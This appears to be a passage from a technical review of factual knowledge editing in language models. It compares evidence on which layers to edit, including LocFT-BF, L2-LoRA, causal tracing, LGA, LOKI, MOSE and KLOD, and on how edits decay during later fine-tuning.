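In all six settings, training at one location preserved more general ability than letting every weight change, but the edits generalized less well. The benefit depended heavily on the model. When every weight could change, Mistral lost nearly two thirds of its general-ability score, while Qwen2.5 lost nothing on ZsRE. Restricting Qwen2.5's edits on ZsRE therefore lowered generalization by 9 points without preventing any damage detectable with these tests.

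Yang and colleagues chose the locations partly by their scores on GSM8K, MMLU and a translation test, which are three of the five benchmarks in the final average. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The search also left out locality, although *KLOD* (2026) later used LocFT-BF as a baseline in work on preserving locality.

### 100,000 edits and a 72-billion-parameter model

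Yang and colleagues then increased the number of ZsRE edits from 3,000 to 100,000 in LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Edit success stayed nearly perfect and the models kept their general ability, but generalization declined. Two specialized editing methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, sharply reduced the models' general ability after about 20,000 edits.

Searching every location in a much larger model would have taken too much compute, so the researchers reused their results from Qwen2.5 7B. In the larger models, they tried editing the layer with the same number and the layer at the same relative depth. The chosen layer in the 7B model is the seventh of 28, so the layer at the same relative depth in the 72-billion-parameter model is the 20th of 80.

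With 1,000 edits, both rules achieved about 99% edit success at every model size, but generalization was 83% in the 7-billion-parameter model and only 65% to 68% in the largest. After 100,000 edits, the largest model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and its general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

These runs trained on all the edits together, so they don't show that one matrix could absorb 100,000 edits arriving one at a time.

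### Protecting the lower layers

One proposed reason that depth matters is that lower layers hold more of the model's general knowledge. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, looked for evidence of this with causal tracing. They added noise to part of the input, restored the original hidden state at one layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. In Llama 2 7B, restoring lower layers had the largest effect. In versions fine-tuned on mathematics or code, the largest effects were in higher layers.

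Tracing changes activations, not weights, so it doesn't directly show which layers are safe to train. A more direct test fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for mathematics with only the lowest or highest layers trainable:

| Trainable layers | MMLU (%) | AddSub, arithmetic problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
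| Highest 4 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training only the two lowest layers did the most damage and produced no measurable learning. Training six low layers did less damage and taught the model more, so restricting an update to fewer layers does not protect the model if they are the wrong layers. Training the highest layers barely affected MMLU.

These results fit the idea that lower layers store world knowledge. But a change in the lowest layers also passes through all the later layers, so editing them could do harm whatever they store.

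Zhang and colleagues used the pattern to design L2-LoRA, which trains every layer but makes changes to the lower ones more costly. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + η Σₗ sₗ‖ΔWₗ‖²

Here ΔWₗ is the LoRA update in layer l, ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and η sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight sₗ can come from causal tracing, but they used a fixed schedule instead to save computation. The weight equals 1 in the lowest third of the network, falls along a cubic curve through the middle third, and stays at a small constant in the top third. Seven eighths of the fall occurs in the first half of the middle third.

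Training Llama 7B on commonsense questions with plain LoRA reduced its MMLU accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1%, while training it with L2-LoRA reduced accuracy only to 28.3%. L2-LoRA also scored 65.6% on ARC-Challenge, one of the tests for the new task, compared with 61.3% for plain LoRA.

The advantage did not last through training on several tasks in a row. After the second task, mathematics, MMLU scores were 23.8% for L2-LoRA and 23.1% for LoRA, and after the third they were 23.6% and 23.3%. Guessing gives about 25%, so by then neither model showed any of the knowledge MMLU tests.

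Zhang and colleagues did not report a version with the same penalty on every layer, so the benefit could come from smaller updates overall rather than from protecting the lower layers. Xie and Alanwar's experiment on Mistral gives some support to the first explanation, since weakening the update uniformly worked about as well as limiting it layer by layer. All the training in *L2-LoRA* was for whole tasks, and a single factual edit might behave differently.

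Researchers disagree about whether the top layers are the safest to edit. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) identifies them as the main site of forgetting, because fine-tuning changes their weights and hidden states most. It recommends training the middle layers, which raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 37.5%, compared with 28% for LoRA in all layers. But a large change near the output doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge. The model needs some of that change to produce different answers, and in the Llama 2 experiment, training the top six layers barely changed the MMLU score.

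### Earlier evidence from CounterFact and real changes in the news

Two studies from 2024 had already compared narrow and broad edits, with conflicting results. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding unedited facts to the training data to limit side effects. With LoRA in all layers, locality was 72.0%. When they trained only layers 3 to 5, it rose to 80.2%, close to the original model's 83.5%.

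The comparison changed both the layers and the training method, because the three-layer version trained the full weight matrices instead of using LoRA. In a separate experiment on the smaller GPT-2 XL, switching from LoRA to full training left locality almost the same (74.3% and 74.4%) but raised generalization by about five points. If GPT-J behaves similarly, most of its gain in locality came from the choice of layers.

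Changing the training data protected neighbouring facts more than restricting the layers did. In the three-layer version, adding the unedited facts to the training data raised locality by 26 points, from 54.2% to 80.2%. Switching from all-layer LoRA to three fully trained layers raised it by eight points.

Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result for narrow edits in *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*. They updated LLaMA 7B with 1,388 real-world changes, such as Oliver Blume replacing Herbert Diess as head of Volkswagen. Their locality score measures how closely the edited model's answers about unchanging facts match the correct ones.

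| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Edit success (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs in the last five layers, all weights | 676 million | 98.2 | 96.2 | 44.5 |
| LoRA in every layer's MLP | 46 million | 98.8 | 97.0 | 55.7 |
| Every weight in the model | 6.7 billion | 99.0 | 98.9 | 45.3 |

Training only the last five layers did as much harm as training the whole model, while the LoRA update did less harm even though it changed every layer. The gap between the five-layer and LoRA versions was similar in Mistral 7B. Keeping an update low-rank can evidently protect a model too, and in this case it mattered more than limiting the number of layers. The result is also evidence against the idea that the top layers are always safe to edit.

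The choice between attention and MLP matrices made a smaller difference. In Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, LoRA learned about 99% of the edits with either type of matrix, but locality was two to four points higher when LoRA was applied to the MLPs. Back and colleagues also found that LoRA stored facts better in MLPs in every setting they tried. AdaLoRA-L edits only attention matrices, so applying it to the MLPs instead might improve its results, though code edits may not behave like factual ones.

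Ge and colleagues also moved a window of three trainable layers through LLaMA 7B and tested portability, the model's ability to answer questions that combine an edited fact with others. Training the middle layers worked best, but the best depth for portability may not be the one that best preserves unrelated facts.

### Can a narrow edit transfer better?

In most of these comparisons, confining an edit to a smaller part of the network preserves more of the model's existing behaviour but leaves the model less able to use the new knowledge elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that reworded questions and neighbouring facts have overlapping hidden states, so an edit that reaches one also reaches the other.

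A narrow edit could still ease the trade-off between generalization and locality in layers that clearly separate prompts the edit should affect from prompts it shouldn't. Gangadhar and Stratos may have found such layers in GPT-J. Training layers 3 to 5 improved both generalization and locality, although the switch away from LoRA could explain the better generalization.

Adding training prompts can recover some of the lost generalization. Yang and colleagues added five versions of each CounterFact prompt with random text in front and trained at the same locations. Generalization rose from 33% to 51% in LLaMA-3, from 40% to 50% in Mistral and from 12% to 45% in Qwen2.5. General ability changed by less than one point in each model.

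But the "reworded" prompts in that test are the edited prompt with irrelevant text in front, so the added training examples closely resembled the test. The gain shows that training can make a narrow edit work despite irrelevant opening text, but not that portability would improve.

Another option is to choose different layers for different edits, as AdaLoRA-L does. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images. On the study's fine-grained tests, always editing the last three layers gave 70.9% generalization and 19.8% locality. Choosing layers separately for each input raised generalization to 76.3% and left locality almost unchanged at 19.7%. However, it lowered the score on the ordinary generalization test from 93.1% to 91.1%.

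Depth may matter much less for side effects if the edit is not always active. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes a system that keeps edits in separate LoRA modules and uses a router to control when they apply. Editing shallow layers still gave worse results and took longer, but the choice of layers had a negligible effect on performance on unedited data.

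## Whether layer scores find the right layers to edit

Trying an edit in every layer takes a long time, so many editing methods choose layers using a score computed on the unedited model, such as AdaLoRA-L's squared gradient. A good score would predict both where an edit will succeed and where it will leave other answers unchanged. Researchers have mostly tested whether scores predict success, and the best-known score does not predict it.

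### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, which measures how much a hidden state contributes to a correct answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method runs the model three times:

1. In a normal run, the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923.
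2. With random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001.
3. With the same noise, the researcher restores the original state at one token and one layer, and the later layers continue from there.

The tracing effect of the restored state is

p(Seattle | noised subject, restored state) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

If the third run gave Seattle a probability of 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, or half the probability that the noise had removed. Restoring more layers gives larger effects, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together and assign the result to the middle one. Hase and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs, five layers at a time.

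Averaged over many facts, tracing results point to the MLPs of early and middle layers, which ROME and MEMIT edit. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, many individual facts had their largest effects outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Tracing and edit success

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit the facts at nine depths. They measured edit success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. An edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.

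If tracing found the right layers, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from each piece of information:

| Information used | Variation explained |
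|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average edit success was above 96% at every depth except the last layer, so most of the 94.7% of variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the gap between that layer and the rest. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing also has little variation left to explain. But tracing did hardly any better on reworded prompts, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points.

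The result held for other editing methods, for ZsRE, for GPT-2 XL, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Even when Hase and colleagues designed a task to resemble tracing, in which they edited the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, tracing added at most 3.2 points.

An edit in one layer may override information that the model gathers in others, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a strong enough addition could outweigh the rest. An edit could therefore place a given fact in many layers, even though only some of them hold it in the unedited model.

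### Tracing and side effects

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis for CounterFact's neighbouring facts, using a score that is highest when the edit doesn't change the probability of the new answer for the neighbour.

| Editor | Variation explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Fine-tuning five layers | 1.4% | 0.1 points |
| ROME | 1.1% | 0.5 points |
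| MEMIT | 0.4% | 0.2 points |

Tracing never added more than 2 points in any of the editing tasks. More surprisingly, the layer explained almost none of the damage to neighbours, which depended far more on the particular fact or on chance.

Layers could still differ in useful ways. A share of 1.1% means the layer averages are spread about a tenth as widely as the individual scores (the square root of 0.011 is 0.105). If individual scores vary a lot, that smaller spread could still matter over thousands of edits. The score also tracks only the new answer, so it would miss a neighbour whose answer changed to something else.

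Layer depth did affect how much an edit to one property of a subject distorted what the model said about its other properties. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to them. Editing later layers generally did less damage by this measure, but earlier layers mostly did better on the other measures, so the best layer depends on which side effect an editor wants to avoid.

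### Why gradient scores need their own test

These results don't directly refute AdaLoRA-L's score. That score depends on how the loss responds to small weight changes, which are closer to an edit than tracing's changes to hidden states. Hase and colleagues tested one other score, which sets MLP outputs to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls. It predicted edit success no better than tracing did, but like tracing, it doesn't use gradients. They also edited only MLPs, while AdaLoRA-L edits attention matrices.

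Their results undermine a common reason for trusting layer scores, the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model seems to hold it. A gradient score may still be useful, but researchers have to make edits to show that it is.

### One layer for every fact

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, researchers edited three models with R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, trying every layer for each fact. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a golden layer.

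On ZsRE, WikiRecent and CounterFact, edit success at the fixed layer was within 2.4 points of edit success at each fact's best layer in all three models. The gap was larger on WikiBio, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma 3 12B. The comparison favours choosing a layer for each fact, because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results, which no real selection method could do.

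A layer that worked well for one dataset usually worked well for others. Choosing the layer using a sample from a different dataset changed edit success by an average of 1.8 points, but the loss was much larger in the worst cases. In Gemma 3, a layer chosen on CounterFact gave 68.1% edit success on WikiBio, compared with 85.2% for one chosen on WikiBio.

The researchers selected these layers by edit success alone. Their results for locality often point to a different part of the network. Each cell below gives the best layer for edit success, then the best for locality, counting from zero:

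| Dataset | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 19 / 47 | 10 / 3 | 18 / 11 |
| WikiBio | 19 / 47 | 13 / 23 | 13 / 15 |
| WikiCounterFact | 15 / 47 | 12 / 30 | 13 / 46 |
| WikiRecent | 17 / 47 | 19 / 24 | 19 / 46 |
| CounterFact | 18 / 47 | 4 / 2 | 35 / 0 |

No layer ever ranked first on both measures. In GPT-2 XL, locality was always highest in the last layer, at more than 99%. Edits there may simply have changed very little, since the last layer was also where ROME did worst in GPT-J.

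But some layers do well on both measures. In Llama 2, edits to layer 2 on CounterFact had 99.7% success and 97.5% locality. Someone choosing by edit success alone would have picked layer 4, where success was 0.3 points higher.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

To avoid trying every layer, the researchers developed Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For a sample of edits, it calculates two gradients in each layer: g for the loss on the old answer and g′ for the loss on the new one. The layer's score is the sum of their dot products:

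score(l) = Σᵢ gᵢ(l) · gᵢ′(l)

LGA's score is high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. AdaLoRA-L uses only the new answer's gradient, which it squares. LGA discards layers with outlier scores, then selects the highest-scoring layer that remains. This was 30 to more than 60 times faster than trying every layer.

*Golden Layers* justifies the score by the size of the weight change an edit needs. To reduce the loss on the new answer by a small amount δ, the smallest sufficient change in a layer has length

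δ / ‖g′‖

A high LGA score guarantees that this length is below a certain limit. But the length depends only on g′, so the argument gives no reason to include the old answer. The argument also assumes that a smaller weight change does less harm, which may not hold across layers. If a layer is sensitive for every prompt, even a small change there could alter many answers.

The experiments only weakly support including the old answer. On WikiBio, the researchers compared LGA with causal tracing, a version of LGA that uses only the new answer, and SaLEM, an earlier method that also uses only the new answer's gradient. Each cell gives edit success, then locality, in per cent.

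| Selection method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 68.9 / 56.9 | 88.2 / 65.2 | 68.2 / 65.5 |
| SaLEM | 40.6 / 25.6 | 84.0 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 80.6 |
| LGA, new answer only | 40.6 / 25.6 | 95.6 / 63.6 | 81.2 / 80.0 |
| LGA | 74.8 / 55.9 | 95.6 / 63.6 | 81.2 / 80.0 |

Adding the old answer greatly improved the layer choice in GPT-2 XL but made no difference in the other two models. LGA had higher edit success than tracing in all three models, but higher locality only in Gemma 3. SaLEM did slightly better than LGA on WikiRecent in GPT-2 XL, with 98.3% edit success and 61.7% locality, compared with 97.4% and 60.6% for LGA.

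A comparison with random layers on ZsRE shows more clearly what LGA predicts. The random results are averages over three layers, and each cell again gives edit success followed by locality.

| Selection method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.4 / 97.0 | 95.8 / 98.9 | 82.0 / 79.9 |
| Causal tracing | 96.7 / 96.1 | 95.9 / 99.2 | 85.8 / 94.2 |
| LGA | 98.5 / 95.4 | 96.3 / 99.3 | 95.4 / 77.4 |

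LGA had the highest edit success in every model, but in two of the three models its locality was lower than when random layers were edited. Some of this gap is expected, because edits to random layers failed more often, and failed edits tend to leave other answers unchanged.

Failed edits can't explain the gap between LGA and tracing in Gemma 3, though. Even if the successful edits caused all the damage, tracing's layer would have lost about 7 points of locality per successful edit, and LGA's about 24. LGA was better at finding where edits succeed, but it led to a layer where they did much more harm. In Llama 2, the selection method hardly mattered for locality. Random layers already reached 98.9%, so even a perfect method could have gained only about one point.

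LGA and AdaLoRA-L also lead to nearly opposite choices of layer. LGA adds up its scores over many edits, so it tends to pick a layer with large gradients for most of them. AdaLoRA-L would probably label such a layer as shared and freeze it. The conflict may be smaller in practice, because the two methods score different matrices and LGA's removal of outliers may exclude the most sensitive layers. But LGA is meant to find layers where edits succeed easily, while AdaLoRA-L is meant to avoid layers where a change is likely to spread.

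### Choosing layers for each edit

Two methods from 2026 choose layers separately for each edit, and both improved on fixed layers. Choosing this way should add little if one layer works for nearly every fact.

Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, score each layer by how closely its activations depend on the model's input and output:

score(l) = λ₁ HSIC(zₗ, output) − λ₂ HSIC(input, zₗ)

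Here zₗ is the activation inside layer l's MLP, the output is the final layer's MLP output, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures statistical dependence and is near zero when two quantities are unrelated. Layers therefore score higher when their activations discard details of the input but keep what matters for the output. For ZsRE, LOKI edits the three highest-scoring layers.

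Measuring dependence requires several examples, so LOKI puts different generated passages, typically five, in front of the edited prompt. The resulting prompts share the same fact and differ only in the added text. The score may therefore reflect how that text affects each layer more than where the model processes the fact.

Eskandar and colleagues tested the selection rule on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 consecutive ZsRE edits, both with and without null-space projection, which confines an update to input directions that the original matrix maps to zero. The results are percentages.

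| Layers | Null-space projection | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 66 | 62 | 20 |
| Chosen for each edit | No | 82 | 79 | 41 |
| Fixed | Yes | 78 | 63 | 85 |
| Chosen for each edit | Yes | 91 | 87 | 87 |

Choosing layers for each edit doubled locality without the projection, but raised it by only two points with the projection. Even with the projection, edit success and generalization improved substantially. Weaker edits can't explain the better locality, because more of the edits succeeded.

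The experiment doesn't show that different facts need different layers, because always editing the same three late layers might have worked just as well as LOKI. The fixed version edited layers 4 to 8, while LOKI chose three layers, mostly late ones. The score may favour late layers automatically, because their activations are closer to the output and further from the input.

Eskandar and colleagues also added their selection rule to AlphaEdit, an extension of MEMIT designed for long series of edits. After one edit, locality was 99% with or without the rule. After 1,000, the rule raised locality from 65% to 78% and edit success from 76% to 94%, but lowered generalization from 88% to 80%. Without the rule, generalization exceeded edit success, which is unusual. If the 76% and 88% figures are transposed, the rule improved all three measures. The choice of layer seems to matter more as edits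 accumulate. The golden-layer search used single edits, so it could not have shown this.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, choose layers by how strongly they respond to the edited prompt. Their method, MOSE, measures this response as

‖σ(xWₗ)‖

where x is the input to layer l's MLP, Wₗ is the MLP's first matrix and σ is its nonlinear function. For each layer, MOSE takes the change in output that the edit requires and divides it by this response and by the size of the weights. It picks the layer with the smallest result and edits that layer and its two neighbours.

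When Xu and colleagues tested layer choices on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, editing ROME's usual layer gave the worst results. Editing one layer chosen by MOSE worked better, and editing its neighbours as well worked best. The number of layers can't explain the difference between the first two versions, because each edited only one. But the test included only one fixed layer, and a better fixed layer might have matched MOSE's choice.

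They conclude that different facts reside in different layers, but better edits don't establish this. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could change facts by editing layers where tracing showed little sign of them.

Both methods beat fixed layers that earlier researchers had chosen partly through causal tracing. Neither group compared its method with the best fixed layer for the model, which is the comparison needed to show that choosing a layer for each edit helps.

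### What this means for shared and target-specific layers

AdaLoRA-L uses its score to decide both which layers to avoid and which to edit. The evidence is stronger for its choice of layers to avoid. When Lin and colleagues froze more of the high-scoring layers and kept the number of edited layers constant, locality improved. LGA's results loosely fit this pattern, since editing its high-scoring layers made edits more successful but often did not improve locality. The label "shared" is therefore reasonable if it means that a change to the layer is likely to affect many prompts, rather than that the layer stores general knowledge.

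The label "target-specific" has much less support. The golden-layer results suggest that the best layer depends more on the model than on the fact, at least for edit success. *LOKI* and MOSE are not good evidence against this, because their gains could come from moving edits to a better depth. Code edits might differ from factual ones, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether each library call needs its own layers.

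Developers could test whether the scores identify layers that suit a particular call by swapping the layers between calls. They would freeze the shared layers, make the torch.linalg.svd edit in the layers chosen for scipy.special.comb and vice versa, and train each edit until it was equally successful. If the scores do identify such layers, locality or portability should get worse after the swap. If nothing changes, a single set of layers would work for every call, and developers would not need to score new calls.

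## What stays exposed when only one layer is edited

Choosing the right layer can reduce side effects, but that layer still processes every prompt. Yang and colleagues searched the whole network to choose the single matrix that LocFT-BF edits in LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Thousands of edits barely changed either model's general ability, but a later retest that measured locality found heavy losses.

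### LocFT-BF's locality after 3,000 edits

*KLOD* reports the retest, which used LocFT-BF's official code, its published settings and the same matrices. Locality here is the share of answer tokens on unrelated prompts for which the edited and original models have the same top prediction. All figures are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Edit success | Locality | General ability: unedited | General ability: edited |
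|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 99.77 | 1.87 | 62.11 | 41.92 |
| LLaMA-3, ZsRE | 99.93 | 51.24 | 62.11 | 62.10 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 99.63 | 8.13 | 54.75 | 50.05 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 99.92 | 68.72 | 54.75 | 57.27 |

After the CounterFact edits, only 1.87% of LLaMA-3's predictions on the locality prompts stayed the same. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave almost the same result. Counting unchanged predictions is stricter than CounterFact's original locality measure, so this score isn't comparable with the scores near 79% that ROME and FT-L reached on GPT-J.

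After the ZsRE edits, LLaMA-3's general ability fell by 0.01 points, but the model changed nearly half of its predictions on unrelated questions. General ability, which Yang and colleagues had used in place of locality, did not reflect this damage. Locality was also low (35.2%) after 3,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikipedia facts. It fell to roughly 30% after 150,000 ZsRE edits.

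Most of the changed predictions did not switch to the new answer from the matching edit. In a variant of LocFT-BF with nearly the same locality on CounterFact (2.02%), the researchers found that about a fifth of the changed tokens had switched to the new answer in the same CounterFact record. On ZsRE, the share was only 0.2%. But the count leaves out new answers from the other 2,999 edits, so edited answers appearing in the wrong places may account for more of the damage than these shares.

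The number of edits seems to matter a lot. FT-M also edits one layer, and it left between 64% and 93% of unrelated answers unchanged in the earlier tests on Llama 2. In *KLOD*, 500 sequential CounterFact edits with FT-M left Qwen2.5 with 1.5% locality, although every edit had succeeded. The models and datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that good locality after one edit is weak evidence of good locality after hundreds.

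### Why the two papers disagree about general ability

Yang and colleagues found that 3,000 CounterFact edits lowered LLaMA-3's average score on five general-ability benchmarks from 57.26% to 57.13%. *KLOD* reports that the same method lowered the average on the same benchmarks from 62.11% to 41.92%. The scores for the unedited model differ by almost five points, so the benchmarks must have been run differently. Only the size of the fall is comparable, and it is 0.1 points in Yang and colleagues' paper and 20.2 in *KLOD*.

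This more likely comes from differences between the two groups' edited models than from benchmark settings, which should have affected the ZsRE results too. On ZsRE, both papers found almost no loss in LLaMA-3. Generalization on CounterFact also differed, at 33.2% for Yang and colleagues and 55.8% in *KLOD*. Scoring explains little of that gap. Yang and colleagues had the model generate its whole answer, while *KLOD*'s main test supplies the correct earlier tokens. When *KLOD* had the model generate answers for 500 of the edits, LocFT-BF still reached 53.0%.

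One possible cause is the token that marks the end of an answer. Yang and colleagues added it to every training answer. *KLOD* reports that only 40 of its 3,000 CounterFact answers are longer than one token, which suggests that its training answers lacked the marker. If so, the missing marker would matter most on CounterFact, where it would otherwise make up half of a typical answer. On ZsRE, where the two papers' results agree, 77% of the answers are longer than one token even without it. But the retest used Yang and colleagues' code, which may have added the marker after the tokens were counted. Neither paper tests this explanation.

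### Changing the loss without changing the layer

*KLOD* attributes part of the damage to the training loss. Cross-entropy does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, so training can reduce it either by raising the correct token's score or by lowering the scores of other tokens.

Suppose a model chooses among four names for OpenAI's chief scientist. These invented probabilities show two edits with exactly the same cross-entropy:

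| Answer | Before (%) | Edit A (%) | Edit B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Sutskever | 60 | 10 | 1 |
| Altman | 20 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Brockman | 10 | 1.7 | 12 |

Edit A raises only Pachocki's score, so the other three names keep their original proportions of 6 to 2 to 1. Edit B also reverses the order of those three. The reversal doesn't change the answer to the edited question, but the same matrix helps to answer who OpenAI's CEO is. If the hidden states for the two questions overlap, an edit that favours Brockman over Altman in the first may also do so in the second.

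Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the correct token's probability approaches 100%, so training goes on strengthening an edit that already works. KLOD, the method that gives the paper its name, replaces cross-entropy with

loss = max(0, log(α/(1−α)) − log(p/(1−p))) + 0.6 D(others) + 1.2 D(prompt)

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and α is a target, set to 0.85. The first term becomes zero once p reaches α, so it stops strengthening the edit. D(others) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities of all the other tokens have moved from the original model's, after rescaling both sets to add up to one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example, D(others) is 0 for Edit A and about 1.43 for Edit B. D(prompt) makes the same comparison for the model's predictions inside the prompt, where an edit shouldn't change anything.

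The versions below add these terms one at a time to show what each contributes. They all train the same matrix in layer 22 of LLaMA-3 on the same 3,000 CounterFact edits, and all have at least 99.6% edit success.

| Training loss | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| Target probability only | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |
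| Target and D(prompt) | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
| Target and D(others) | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| All three terms (KLOD) | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |

Stopping at 85% by itself barely improved locality. Preserving the predictions inside the prompt restored most of the lost general ability, but the model still changed 91% of its predictions on the locality prompts. Most of the improvement in locality came from preserving the other answers. On ZsRE, however, either preservation term alone raised locality from 51% to 81–82%, and both together raised it to 86%.

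Generalization on CounterFact fell from 55.83% to 47.37%, so some of the better locality may come from edits that affect fewer prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with the target raised to almost 100%, generalization was 62.35% and locality was 19.48%, both higher than with cross-entropy. In Qwen2.5, the standard target of 85% raised generalization from 55.20% to 68.10% and locality from 8.13% to 29.45%.

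The layer and matrix stayed fixed, so none of these gains came from choosing a better location. KLOD's loss also doesn't include any neighbouring prompts, so it has no direct way to make the edit ignore them. KLOD probably helps mainly by limiting what the edit writes, so that a neighbouring prompt that receives part of the change is pushed towards the new answer without reshuffling all the other answers.

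The D(others) term protected other knowledge most when the original model gave the new answer a low probability. For the quarter of CounterFact edits with the least likely answers, adding the term improved locality by 46 points, compared with 33 for the quarter with the most likely ones. An unlikely answer requires a larger change to the model, which can cause more side effects. ZsRE showed no clear pattern of this kind.

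Even with KLOD, edits changed many unrelated predictions, including 55% of LLaMA-3's and 71% of Qwen2.5's on CounterFact's locality prompts. Qwen2.5's locality also fell from 44.9% after 500 edits to 34.1% after 1,000. KLOD took about 0.4 seconds per CounterFact edit, roughly twice as long as LocFT-BF, because it also computes the original model's predictions.

### Freezing the layers that hold an edit

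Lin and colleagues believe that shared layers store general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes those layers to protect it. This protection is hard to test directly because nobody knows exactly which weights hold a piece of knowledge from the original training. Edits make a cleaner test, since the editor knows which layers changed. If freezing a layer protects the knowledge it stores, freezing the edited layers during later training should preserve the edits.

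Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, edited several models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned them on 170,000 examples of commonsense reasoning and found that many edits did not survive. After 1,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 2's edit success was 93.2%, but LoRA fine-tuning reduced it to 50.5%, not far above the unedited model's 45.6%. Losing an edit didn't always bring back the old answer. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

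AlphaEdit had changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2, so they then fine-tuned either just those five layers or just the others. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of weight changes separately. Their main finding was that training only the unedited layers destroyed more edits than training every layer. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, they reported 60.3% edit success when they trained only the unedited layers, compared with 90.6% when they trained every layer.

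This comparison appears to mix two models. The 90.6% is in a table labelled Llama 2, but it matches the paper's result for GPT-2 XL, as do the accompanying scores for paraphrases and neighbours. Elsewhere, the paper gives Llama 2's result for training every layer, and using that result reverses the finding. The table shows edit success in per cent.

| Layers trained after the edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
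|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| All | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only the unedited layers | 72.0 | 60.3 |

This correction assumes that the last two rows come from Llama 2. Their neighbour scores support this, because they are close to Llama 2's other results and well above GPT-2 XL's. On these figures, freezing the edited layers preserved slightly more edits than training everything. But edit success still fell by 28 points with 100 edits and by 39 with 1,000, even though the weights that AlphaEdit had edited did not change.

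The result was different on GPT-J. After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, edit success was 99.1%. It fell to 89.9% when Cheng and colleagues trained every layer, to 86.4% when they froze the edited layers, and only to 95.8% when they trained just the edited layers. After 100 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, edit success stayed at 100% whichever layers they trained.

Training other layers can undo an edit without changing the weights that hold it. AlphaEdit's changes respond to particular input vectors, and training layers 1 to 3 can alter the vectors that reach the frozen layers so that they no longer trigger the edit properly. Training the layers after 8 can alter how the model uses the result. The losses therefore don't require edited knowledge to be distributed across the network, though Cheng and colleagues take them as a sign that it is.

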